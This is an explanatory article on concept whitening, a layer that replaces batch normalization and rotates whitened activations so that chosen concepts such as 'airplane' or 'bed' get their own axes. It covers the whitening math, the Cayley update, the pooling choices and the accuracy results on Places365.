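# Concept whitening and related methods for aligning neurons with chosen concepts

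## Neurons, concepts and the rotation that whitening leaves free

Concept whitening is a way of building a neural network so that some of its internal numbers represent concepts people have named. The hidden layers of an ordinary image classifier produce hundreds of unlabelled numbers for each picture. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces one standard component of such a network with one that gives each chosen concept, such as "airplane" or "bed", its own coordinate. Researchers have since applied the idea to molecules, crystals and medical scans, and other methods have the same aim. A named coordinate is harder to interpret than it looks. Chen and colleagues present their method as a partial explanation that helps show how a layer arranges the chosen concepts but does not fully account for the network's computation.

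### What a hidden layer computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each number a hidden layer produces is the activation of one neuron. A layer with d neurons turns every input into a point in a d-dimensional latent space, with one axis per neuron. In convolutional networks, which have long been used for images, a channel takes the place of a neuron. A small filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map.

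Training adjusts the weights to make the final answers right, regardless of what any single coordinate means. Suppose the next step multiplies the latent vector z by a weight matrix V. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, with QᵀQ = I), Vz = (VQ)(Qᵀz), so replacing z with Qᵀz and V with VQ leaves the output unchanged. The information that a picture contains a bed may therefore lie along one axis or be spread across three hundred, and one neuron may respond to beds, sand and sunsets, with no loss of accuracy.

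Concepts mix more when a layer has to represent more of them than it has channels. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, trained simple classifiers to find 660 kinds of object and object part in the last convolutional layer of several image networks. One of these networks, ResNet18, has 512 channels in that layer, so the 660 concepts cannot each have their own axis, or even all be at right angles to one another.

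ReLU limits the freedom to rotate, because it acts on each coordinate separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. This may partly explain why some neurons have a recognizable meaning. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared each channel's activity with a library of labelled visual concepts, and found that channels matched concepts considerably better than a random, equally powerful set of axes did. Chen and colleagues accept this finding but object to what people infer from it, because a channel that responds to airplanes need not hold all, or even most, of the layer's information about airplanes.

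For a coordinate to stand for a concept, Chen and colleagues require it to rank pictures by that concept, so that pictures from the concept dataset for "airplane" score higher on the airplane axis than other pictures do. Readers of the axis will usually assume more. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) defines a disentangled representation as one whose single units respond to changes in a single underlying factor and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. One could also require that the rest of the layer contain no information about the concept. An axis can rank every airplane above every other picture and still fail both tests.

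### Concept directions in a finished network

Before concept whitening, researchers usually looked for concepts in a network after training, without changing the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these post hoc methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (thirty can be enough) and a set of random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this classifier's flat boundary and points toward the striped side.

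Let h(z) be the network's score for "zebra" at the latent point z. The directional derivative ∇h(z)·v is the rate at which that score rises as z moves along the concept vector v, and the TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so to filter out meaningless ones, Kim and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures and discard a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

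Zhou and Sun's group built its 660 classifiers for interpretable basis decomposition, a method that works on the network's last layer, where the score for a class is the product of the latent vector and a class weight vector w. The method rewrites w as s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r, where each q is a concept vector, each s is a positive coefficient and r is a remainder. For one picture of a living room, wall accounted for 24.8% of the score, sofa for 9.3%, table for 6.25% and the unlabelled remainder for 40.2%. The remainder's share is useful because it measures how much of the decision the concept vocabulary doesn't cover.

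Both methods assume that the examples of a concept lie on one side of a flat boundary in latent space. Chen and colleagues object that the network was not trained to place them there. In practice the assumption holds to a degree. The concept classifiers of Zhou and colleagues reached a mean average precision, out of a possible 1, of 0.625 on AlexNet, an early image network, and 0.804 on the much deeper ResNet50.

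A recent result challenges the idea that such a search finds the only direction for a concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender in the vectors that BERT, an older language model, computes for short biographies. They estimated a gender subspace with ordinary logistic regression and another with LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts. A classifier could recover gender from either subspace as well as from the whole vector. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost no recoverable gender information, but removing the logistic-regression subspace still left plenty. BERT's vectors thus carry the information redundantly, so finding one good direction does not mean finding all of it.

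### Two geometric objections

Chen and colleagues also argue that directions in an ordinary latent space can mislead because of the shape and position of the data. If the mean μ of the latent points lies far from the origin, the arrows from the origin to different groups of points all point in nearly the same direction. For example, if one concept is centred at (10, 11) and another at (11, 10), the cosine of the angle between their arrows is 0.995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. Subtracting the mean, (10.5, 10.5), makes the two arrows point in exactly opposite directions.

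Centering the activations is easy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and TCAV in particular is little affected when they are off-center. A concept activation vector is the normal to a classifier's decision boundary, and a classifier with an offset term finds the same normal wherever the activations are centered.

Centring the data does not help if the cloud is elongated. Covariance and correlation describe the cloud's shape. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and a coordinate's covariance with itself is its variance. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. The matrix Σ contains all the covariances of a layer, with the variances on its diagonal. For example, a two-dimensional cloud with zero mean, unit variance in both coordinates and a correlation of 0.9 stretches along the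 diagonal. If two concepts have their centres at (1.2, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.2), the cosine between the centres is about 0.9. The concepts look like near-synonyms, though most of the similarity comes from the stretch that all the data share.

Using classifier directions instead of centres does not settle the matter here. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier, finds each concept's direction by multiplying its centre by Σ⁻¹, on the assumption that each concept's examples scatter in the same way as the whole cloud. The resulting directions for these two concepts have a cosine of about −0.9, so the concepts now look like opposites.

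Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield vectors far from orthogonal, and they treat this as a natural property that an analyst can exploit. But a large inner product in an ordinary latent space can reflect either similar meaning or the way the data are distributed in that space. Large inner products are also common. For seven everyday concepts in a standard ResNet18, Chen and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.74 between pictures of different concepts.

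### Batch normalization and whitening

Many networks already contain batch normalization, which performs part of whitening. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. The method normalizes each coordinate separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the current small batch of training examples. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, so that the network can undo the normalization where that helps. In a convolutional layer, all positions of a feature map share the same statistics. With batch normalization, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

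Batch normalization standardizes the coordinates but leaves their correlations in place. The normalization step doesn't change the stretched cloud above, because its coordinates already have zero mean and unit variance. Ioffe and Szegedy considered removing the correlations too, but decided against it because it took too much computation. Every step requires the full covariance matrix, its inverse square root and the derivatives of both. A small batch also often has fewer examples than the layer has activations, and then the covariance matrix has no inverse.

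Removing the correlations as well is whitening. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, define it as a linear map W that turns a random vector with covariance matrix Σ into one whose covariance matrix is the identity: unit variance everywhere on the diagonal and zero correlation off it. In a network one subtracts the mean first. The covariance of the transformed vector is WΣWᵀ, and setting this equal to I and rearranging gives the condition

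WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Infinitely many matrices satisfy it. ZCA whitening uses W = Σ^(−1/2), the only symmetric solution, which keeps the new coordinates as close as possible to the old ones in squared distance. Cholesky whitening factors Σ⁻¹ into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, and uses W = Lᵀ. PCA whitening rotates the data onto their directions of greatest variance and then rescales each of these. All such solutions differ from one another only by an orthogonal transformation. That any orthogonal Q will do takes two lines to prove. If W whitens the data and QQᵀ = I, then

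(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW
= WᵀW = Σ⁻¹,

so QᵀW whitens them too.

In the stretched cloud example, ZCA whitening moves the two concept centres to about (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4), each on its own axis. PCA whitening moves them to about (1, 1) and (1, −1), halfway between the axes. The angle between them is 90° in both cases because every whitening matrix W gives the same inner product, aᵀΣ⁻¹b, for the whitened vectors Wa and Wb. Whitening therefore fixes the concepts' positions relative to one another but not relative to the axes. ZCA aligns them with the axes here only by coincidence. In a layer with 512 channels, the rotation that whitening leaves free has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 degrees of freedom.

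The choice of whitening matrix has practical effects even without concept alignment. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, applied five whitening and related transforms to the pixels of small synthetic images and tested whether sixteen explanation methods then picked out the pixels that mattered. Symmetric transforms such as ZCA helped most. Cholesky whitening, whose result depends on pixel order, helped less. The gains varied between methods, and none of the transforms consistently prevented explanations from highlighting irrelevant background. The study whitened inputs rather than hidden layers, but its results suggest that decorrelating coordinates is not enough to make them meaningful.

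After whitening a layer, concept whitening uses sets of example images to learn the rotation Q that makes each concept's examples score as high as possible on that concept's axis. The concept labels determine only one axis per concept. With three concepts in a layer of 512 channels, the labels don't constrain how the other 509 axes rotate among themselves.

### Fixing the rotation without labels

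Labels take effort to produce, and someone has to decide beforehand which concepts matter. Many researchers have tried to find the right axes from the data alone. The classical method is independent component analysis, which is usually illustrated with two speakers and two microphones in a room. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings. *σ-PCA* (2023) explains that one can do this by first whitening the recordings and then finding the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible.

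The method works because independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the example of a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The two numbers are uncorrelated, yet whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. Mixtures of independent signals also tend to look more Gaussian (closer to the bell curve) than the signals themselves, so the original signals can be recovered by searching for the least Gaussian directions. This search fails if the signals themselves are Gaussian, because a whitened Gaussian cloud is perfectly round. Every rotation of it has the same distribution, so the data contain no information about the axes. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts how statisticians met the same obstacle decades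 earlier in factor analysis, where it was called "factor rotation".

Deep learning researchers took up the problem with the variational autoencoder, or VAE. One half compresses an image into a few latent numbers, and the other half rebuilds the image from them. Training adds noise to the latent numbers, and a penalty pulls them towards independent standard Gaussians. The β-VAE multiplies that penalty by a factor β, usually greater than 1. Burgess and colleagues trained both versions on pictures of a single blurred blob at varying positions. The ordinary VAE spread the blob's horizontal and vertical position over four latent numbers, while the β-VAE, with β set to 150, used two.

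*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) points out that every rotation of the latent space allows equally good reconstruction, so it is not obvious why the β-VAE should prefer these axes. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that it prefers them because some factors matter more than others for reconstruction. For example, placing a sprite a few pixels off increases the error more than drawing it slightly the wrong size. The network therefore does best to encode each factor with a different precision, and because the noise acts on each coordinate separately, it can do so only by giving each factor its own coordinate. On this account, the alignment results from the convenient modelling choice of separate noise for each coordinate and from how much each factor affects the pixels, neither of which has much to do with human concepts.

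Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method of this kind can work in general. Suppose two or more independent factors z generate the images. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on all the coordinates of z. The same images, with the same frequencies, can be generated from either z or f(z). A method that uses only images cannot distinguish the two cases, so its axes must be wrong for at least one of them. Choosing between them requires further assumptions about the model and the data. Independent component analysis avoids this problem by assuming linear mixing and non-Gaussian signals.

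The theorem does not rule out success on real data, which may have a helpful structure. So Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without using the true labels.

Later work has looked for assumptions that would be enough. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that small changes in different factors move the image in directions at right angles to one another. With further conditions, including that every combination of factor values can occur, this determines the factors even when they are statistically dependent and the mixing is nonlinear. The proof reads more naturally as an example of the kind of assumption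 the impossibility result shows is needed, a definite one about how factors produce images, than as the challenge to that result that the paper presents it as. It recovers the factors only up to their order and a rescaling of each, so someone must still look at coordinate seven and decide that it is hair length. A concept that a doctor cares about, such as a lesion wider than 10 mm, may also not be one of the factors.

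Supervision can also take forms other than a rotation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions. A sparse embedding represents each item, often a word, by a long vector in which most coordinates are zero, which makes the few nonzero coordinates more likely to be meaningful on their own.

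## How a concept whitening layer works

Concept whitening uses labels only to choose the rotation that whitening leaves free. The layer designed by Chen and colleagues takes the place of one batch normalization layer and turns each latent vector z into

ẑ = QᵀW(z − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the current batch, W is a whitening matrix computed from that batch, and Q is an orthogonal matrix that training adjusts gradually. The columns of Q, written q₁, q₂ and so on, are the layer's axes. Output coordinate j is the inner product of qⱼ with the whitened vector. In a layer with d channels and k chosen concepts, each of the first k columns is assigned to one concept. The other d − k columns are free axes with no assigned concept.

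A layer with only two channels is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose its activations have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]],

so that each channel has variance 5 and their correlation is 0.8. After centring, the airplane pictures have their mean at (6, 6) and the bed pictures at (0, 3). The cosine between the two means is 0.71.

### Centring and whitening a batch

Chen and colleagues use ZCA whitening, W = Σ^(−1/2). The textbook way to compute it is an eigendecomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of one another, in the sense of zero correlation. ZCA then divides by the standard deviation along each direction. In the example, the variance is 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). ZCA shrinks the diagonal direction by a factor of three and leaves the other alone, which gives

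W = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]].

The airplane mean moves to (2, 2) and the bed mean to (−1, 2). The cosine between them falls to 0.32.

In a layer with hundreds of channels, eigendecomposition runs slowly on graphics processors and sometimes fails to converge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, replaced it with a procedure called IterNorm that needs only matrix multiplications, and Chen and colleagues adopted it. IterNorm first divides Σ by its trace, the sum of the channel variances. The resulting matrix Σₙ has eigenvalues that add up to 1, which guarantees that the next step converges. Starting from P₀ = I, IterNorm then repeats Newton's iteration

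Pₜ = ½(3Pₜ₋₁ − Pₜ₋₁³Σₙ).

The matrices Pₜ approach Σₙ^(−1/2), and dividing the last one by the square root of the trace gives W. Along an eigenvector of Σₙ with eigenvalue λ, Pₜ multiplies by a number p, and each step replaces p with ½(3p − λp³). This number stops changing when λp² = 1, which means the variance along that direction has become 1. While λp² is small, each step multiplies p by only about 1.5, so directions with little variance need many steps.

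The number of steps therefore determines how complete the whitening is. In the two-channel example, the eigenvalues after division by the trace are 0.9 and 0.1, and five steps bring the variance along the weaker direction to 0.995. In a layer with 512 channels, the average eigenvalue after the same division is 1/512. Five steps bring the variance along a direction with that eigenvalue to only about 0.11, while ten steps bring it to 0.996.

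Huang and colleagues regard the slow convergence as an advantage. A batch gives poor estimates of the weakest directions, which may hold mostly noise, and stretching them to full size makes the output for one picture depend heavily on the other pictures in its batch. When they tried between zero and seven steps on an image classifier, seven gave clearly worse test results, and they settled on five. The method is also faster than eigendecomposition. For 64 channels, a forward and backward pass took 7.4 milliseconds with five steps, compared with 15.9 for eigendecomposition. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which using fewer steps, or whitening the channels in small separate groups, makes training steadier but the whitening less complete.

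Incomplete whitening matters more for a concept layer than for a network that whitens only to train faster, because the concept layer also applies a rotation, Q, to the whitened activations. If the activations still have less variance in some directions than in others, rotating them brings back correlations between the new axes. Whitening in groups is a poor fit for the same reason, since channels in different groups stay correlated and Q then mixes them.

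So far z has been a vector, but a convolutional layer produces a feature map for each channel. The concept whitening layer therefore treats every position in every picture as a separate example. With 256 pictures and maps of 7 × 7 positions, it computes the mean and covariance from 12,544 vectors. This eases the shortage of examples that led Ioffe and Szegedy to avoid whitening, although neighbouring positions in one picture are too similar to count as independent. IterNorm also adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that the inverse always exists. The layer multiplies the vector at every position by the same QᵀW and arranges the results back into maps, so map j shows where in the picture the direction qⱼ is active.

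Whitening in this way removes correlation between axes across positions, but not necessarily between their averages over whole pictures. If two axes tend to be active in the same pictures but at different positions, they can be uncorrelated across positions while their picture averages are still correlated.

During training, gradients pass through μ and W, because both depend on the earlier layers' weights. At test time there may be only one picture, so Chen and colleagues use running averages, as batch normalization does. After each training batch, the stored mean and whitening matrix move a small fraction of the way towards the batch's values, and testing uses the stored ones. The layer is then a fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset). Huang and colleagues note that such a map can merge with a neighbouring convolution, so whitening adds no computation at test time, and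 multiplying by Qᵀ as well doesn't change this. As long as the whitening matrix has full rank, the map is also invertible, so the layer keeps everything the earlier layers computed about a concept such as beds, whether on the bed axis or on others.

### The alignment objective

Let ψ(x) be the whitened latent vector of a picture x. Chen and colleagues choose the axes to

maximize Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀψ(xᵢ), subject to QᵀQ = I,

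where j runs over the k concepts and i over the nⱼ pictures in the dataset for concept j. The expression is the average airplane activation of the airplane pictures, plus the average bed activation of the bed pictures, and so on. Because the inner product is linear, the average for concept j equals qⱼᵀmⱼ, where mⱼ is the mean of that concept's whitened vectors. If the example layer starts with Q = I, both concepts score 2 on their own axes and the objective is 4.

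The constraint fixes the length of every axis at 1, because otherwise lengthening the axes could increase the objective without limit. It also keeps the axes at right angles, so two concepts cannot share a direction.

The objective uses only positive examples, so no term penalizes a bed picture for a high airplane score, even though Chen and colleagues want pictures of other things to score lower on the airplane axis than airplanes do. Centring partly makes up for this, though it is weaker than directly comparing airplanes with beds. It sets the average activation of the main training data to zero on every axis, so a high average score for airplanes is high relative to the average picture in that data.

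The lack of negative examples could matter when the concept pictures differ in style from the main data. In their scene experiments, Chen and colleagues cropped the concept pictures from larger photographs, while the main data were whole scenes. Any feature that cropped objects share contributes to every mⱼ, so pointing any axis towards that feature increases the objective. The feature would not help a classifier trained to tell the concepts apart.

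### Alternating between the task and the rotation

Training alternates between task steps and rotation steps. In a task step, the algorithm processes a batch from the main dataset and uses gradient descent on the classification loss to update the weights before and after the concept layer. It also updates the running averages of μ and W but keeps Q fixed. After every 20 task steps, it runs one rotation step, in which it processes one batch of pictures per concept and updates only Q.

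The rotation step uses the gradient of the loss, where the loss is the negative of the objective. This gradient is a matrix G with the same shape as Q. Its column for concept j is −mⱼ, estimated from the batch. Its columns for the free axes are zero, so those axes move only because they must stay perpendicular to the concept axes. Since a single batch gives a noisy estimate, the algorithm blends G with the gradients from earlier rotation steps.

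This division of labour means that the concept pictures never train the feature extractor, the part of the network before the layer. Only the main task changes those weights. Alignment can therefore find only concepts that the features already encode. Whatever the rotation, qⱼᵀmⱼ can't exceed ‖mⱼ‖, the length of the whitened mean. If the features don't distinguish airplanes from ordinary pictures at all, that mean lies near the origin, and the "airplane" axis will point in a more or less arbitrary direction. The axis keeps its label even then, so a user has to check separately whether it represents airplanes.

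The concept pictures can influence the network's other weights indirectly. In most image networks a ReLU follows the normalization layer, so the choice of axes affects what reaches the next layer. Later task steps then adjust the weights before and after the normalization layer to suit the new axes. The gradient for these adjustments still comes from the task, and nothing trains the features to represent beds better.

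The layer can replace batch normalization even in a trained network. Chen and colleagues started from the network's other weights and found that the model usually converged within one more epoch, a single pass over the training data, with little change in accuracy. ZCA probably helps because it keeps the whitened coordinates as close as possible to the original ones before Q rotates them.

### The Cayley update

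An ordinary gradient step would replace Q with Q − ηG, where η is the step size. This breaks the constraint. In the example, with Q = I and η = 0.1, the two columns become (1.2, 0.2) and (−0.1, 1.2), which are longer than 1 and no longer perpendicular. Chen and colleagues instead use a Cayley transform, which turns the axes without stretching them. It first combines the gradient and the current axes into

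A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

and then sets

Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q.

Swapping rows and columns in A reverses its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. Matrices with this property are called skew-symmetric. Write B for (η/2)A and C for the factor (I + B)⁻¹(I − B). Since Bᵀ = −B, the transpose of C is (I + B)(I − B)⁻¹, and so

CᵀC = (I + B)(I − B)⁻¹(I + B)⁻¹(I − B).

All four factors are built from the same matrix B, so they can be reordered and cancel to leave I. Then Q_newᵀQ_new = QᵀCᵀCQ = QᵀQ = I. The inverse in the formula always exists because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are zero or purely imaginary, so I + B has no zero eigenvalue. In exact arithmetic, the new axes are orthonormal for every step size and need no separate correction.

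Small steps also reduce the loss, which initially changes at the rate −½‖A‖² as η increases from zero, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. *orthoDr* (2018), which presents statistical software built on the same update, describes the matrices produced by different values of η as a descent path. This path curves through the set of orthogonal matrices, so searching along it for a good step size is called a curvilinear search. The algorithm tries a step and, if the loss hasn't fallen far enough, tries a shorter one.

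The two-channel layer shows why the step size needs a search. With Q = I, the columns of G are (−2, −2) and (1, −2), and

A = [[0, 3], [−3, 0]].

For this A, the Cayley update turns both axes anticlockwise by 2 arctan(3η/2). A turn of φ gives an objective of 4 cos φ + 3 sin φ, which reaches its maximum of 5 at about 36.9°. A step size η of 2/9 gives exactly this angle. A step size of 1 turns the axes in the right direction, but the turn of about 113° is too large and lowers the objective from 4 to 1.2. Chen and colleagues report that the fixed learning rate used in some earlier work with Cayley transforms did not work well in their setting.

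The update has two drawbacks. First, it stops wherever A = 0, which happens at the best rotation but also at the worst one and at saddle points in between. Chen and colleagues expect most of these points to be saddles in a high-dimensional layer, and they rely on noise in the batch gradients to move Q away from them. Second, the update requires a matrix inverse. *Efficient Riemannian Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold via the Cayley Transform* (2020) describes the inverse as too computationally demanding for large networks and approximates the update by repeated multiplication. (The Stiefel manifold is the set of matrices with orthonormal columns.) Concept whitening still uses the inverse, but rarely. A rotation step usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and with 20 task batches between steps, Chen and colleagues saw no significant slowdown compared with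 batch normalization.

The method has changed little since 2020. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025), which applies the layer to crystals, still uses Newton iterations for whitening, a Cayley update, and a backtracking search for the step size.

### From a feature map to one activation

The objective needs one number per picture and concept, but a convolutional layer gives a whole map. Chen and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the map to a concept activation:

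- the mean of all values
- the maximum value
- the mean of the positive values
- the mean after max-pooling, which divides the map into small blocks and keeps the largest value in each

Different ways of reducing a feature map to one number can rank the same pictures differently. Suppose a small object produces a 4 × 4 map with the value 8 at one position and −1 everywhere else, while a uniform texture produces a map with the value 1 everywhere. The texture scores higher by the plain mean, with 1 against about −0.44. The object scores higher by the maximum or the mean of positive values, with 8 against 1. Max-pooling in 2 × 2 blocks and then averaging gives similar scores, 1.25 for the object and 1 for the texture.

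Chen and colleagues compared the four by putting the layer at two depths of a ResNet18 and measuring the AUC for three concepts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the concept scores higher on the concept's axis than a randomly chosen picture of something else, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Pooling | Airplane, layer 2 | Airplane, layer 16 | Bed, layer 2 | Bed, layer 16 | Person, layer 2 | Person, layer 16 |
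|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 0.716 | 0.992 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.759 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positives | 0.798 | 0.992 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
| Mean after max-pooling | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

The maximum does badly for airplanes and beds in layer 2, where the useful evidence is colour and texture spread across the image. The plain mean does worst in layer 16, where an object may occupy only one or two positions. The mean after max-pooling is best or close to best in every column except beds in layer 16, and Chen and colleagues used it in their main experiments. It behaves more like a mean on the large maps of early layers and more like a maximum on the small maps of later layers.

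Pooling also affects what an axis represents. In layer 2, the pictures with the highest "bed" activation had warm colours when Chen and colleagues used the plain mean, but boundaries between colours when they used the maximum. For "person", the top pictures had dense texture under the plain mean, and dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light under the mean after max-pooling. The concept pictures and the network architecture were the same each time. A claim such as "this layer represents beds by warm colours" should therefore state the pooling rule.

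### The exact solution for fixed features

Chen and colleagues describe the search for Q as a linear objective with quadratic constraints. This class of problems is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every problem in it efficiently. But this particular problem is easy if the features are fixed and the activation is linear in qⱼ, as it is for plain vectors or mean pooling. It is then the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to find the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of points onto another. An exact solution has been known since the 1960s.

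To find the solution, place the whitened concept means side by side as the columns of a d × k matrix M, and let Qₖ contain the k concept axes. The objective is the sum of the diagonal entries of QₖᵀM, its trace. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, …, sₖ. Substituting this and reordering the product inside the trace gives

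tr(QₖᵀM) = tr(S VᵀQₖᵀU) = Σᵢ sᵢ(VᵀQₖᵀU)ᵢᵢ.

Each diagonal entry of VᵀQₖᵀU is the inner product of two unit vectors, so it is at most 1, and the objective is at most s₁ + … + sₖ. Choosing Qₖ = UVᵀ makes all those entries equal to 1 and reaches this bound. The free axes can then be any orthonormal set perpendicular to the concept axes. The Cayley update can rotate the axes but not reflect them. If the best concept axes require a reflection, reversing one free axis turns it into a rotation.

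In the example, M has the columns (2, 2) and (−1, 2), and its singular values are 3 and 2. The best axes are (0.8, 0.6) for airplanes and (−0.6, 0.8) for beds. On these axes, the airplane mean has coordinates (2.8, 0.4) and the bed mean has (0.4, 2.2). The objective rises from 4 to 2.8 + 2.2 = 5, which is the sum of the singular values. The single well-chosen Cayley step reached the same maximum.

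There are still good reasons to use an iterative method. During training, the network has only estimates of the concept means from small batches, and an exact solution for one batch would fit its noise. The features also change as the task steps update the earlier layers, so an exact solution would soon be out of date, and a sudden large rotation would force the later layers to readjust. Small steps avoid both problems, although running averages of the concept means would also reduce the noise. Max-pooling provides a stronger reason. The positions it selects depend on the direction of qⱼ, so the activation is no longer linear in qⱼ and no single matrix M summarizes the concept pictures. The Procrustes formula does not solve that problem, while the gradient method needs only the average of the whitened vectors at the positions max-pooling currently selects.

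The exact solution is practical when the features are fixed. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, derived it for a closely related objective, the total correlation between each latent dimension and its own labelled variable. With yes-or-no labels on the same data, their version differs from concept whitening only in its weights. It multiplies the mean of a concept found in a fraction p of the examples by √(p/(1 − p)), so rare concepts count for less, whereas Chen and colleagues weight all concepts equally. Łazęcka and Szczurek applied their transformations to image representations from three pretrained models, with 20 animal classes as labels and no retraining. The resulting dimensions followed their classes much more closely than the best single dimensions of the original representations.

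Even with the best rotation, the average airplane scores 0.4 on the bed axis and the average bed 0.4 on the airplane axis. Rotation preserves angles, so the cosine between the whitened means stays at 0.32 for any Q. Pointing the airplane axis at the airplane mean would bring the average airplane's bed score to zero, but the average bed would then score 0.71 on the airplane axis. Concepts can all have zero average scores on one another's axes only if their whitened means are already perpendicular.

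Dropping the requirement of perpendicular axes makes other compromises possible, and Łazęcka and Szczurek proved how they compare. Their theorem ranks three choices by how strongly each dimension follows its own label. Axes that each point straight at their own concept come first, perpendicular axes second, and axes that exclude every other concept third. All three coincide when the whitened concept directions are mutually perpendicular. In the two-channel example they give these values:

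| Choice of unit-length axes | Airplane and bed scores on their own axes | Airplane score on bed axis | Bed score on airplane axis | Correlation between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each points at its own concept mean | 2.83 and 2.24 (total 5.06) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Perpendicular, as in concept whitening | 2.80 and 2.20 (total 5.00) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Each excludes the other concept | 2.68 and 2.12 (total 4.80) | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

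Making the axes perpendicular barely reduces alignment here and roughly halves the cross-scores. Eliminating the cross-scores would require correlated outputs, which whitening prevents. The problem gets harder as concepts overlap more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky", which often occur together, and they suggest giving related concepts a shared subspace instead of perpendicular axes.

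## The original tests on scenes and skin lesions

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on networks that recognize scenes. The main task was to sort photographs from the Places365 data set into categories such as "bedroom", "airfield" and "library". The concepts came from a different data set, MS COCO, so the Places365 photographs needed no concept labels. MS COCO has boxes marking 80 kinds of everyday object, and they cropped its photographs to these boxes. The concept data set for "bed", for example, consists of cut-out beds.

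### Accuracy before and after

For each run, they took a network already trained on Places365, replaced one batch normalization layer with a concept whitening layer, chose three concepts at random and trained for one more epoch. The table gives averages over five runs and different positions of the layer. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which the network's first choice is right.

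| Network | Top-1, original | Top-1, with CW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | −0.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | −0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | +0.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | +0.2 |

Top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right answer is among the network's first five, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In a separate test on ResNet18, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point as the number of concepts trained at once rose from three to nine.

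The slight gains for ResNet50 and DenseNet161 may come entirely from the extra epoch of training that the whitened networks had and the originals did not. Comparing different positions of the whitening layer avoids this problem, since every whitened network had the same extra epoch. ResNet50 reached 55.2% or 55.3% with the layer at any of the five earliest positions tested, but only 54.6% to 54.8% at later ones. ResNet18 fell from 54.0% at layers 4 to 10 to 53.5% at layer 16. Late placement therefore seems to lower accuracy by about half a point, though the concept axes work best in the late layers.

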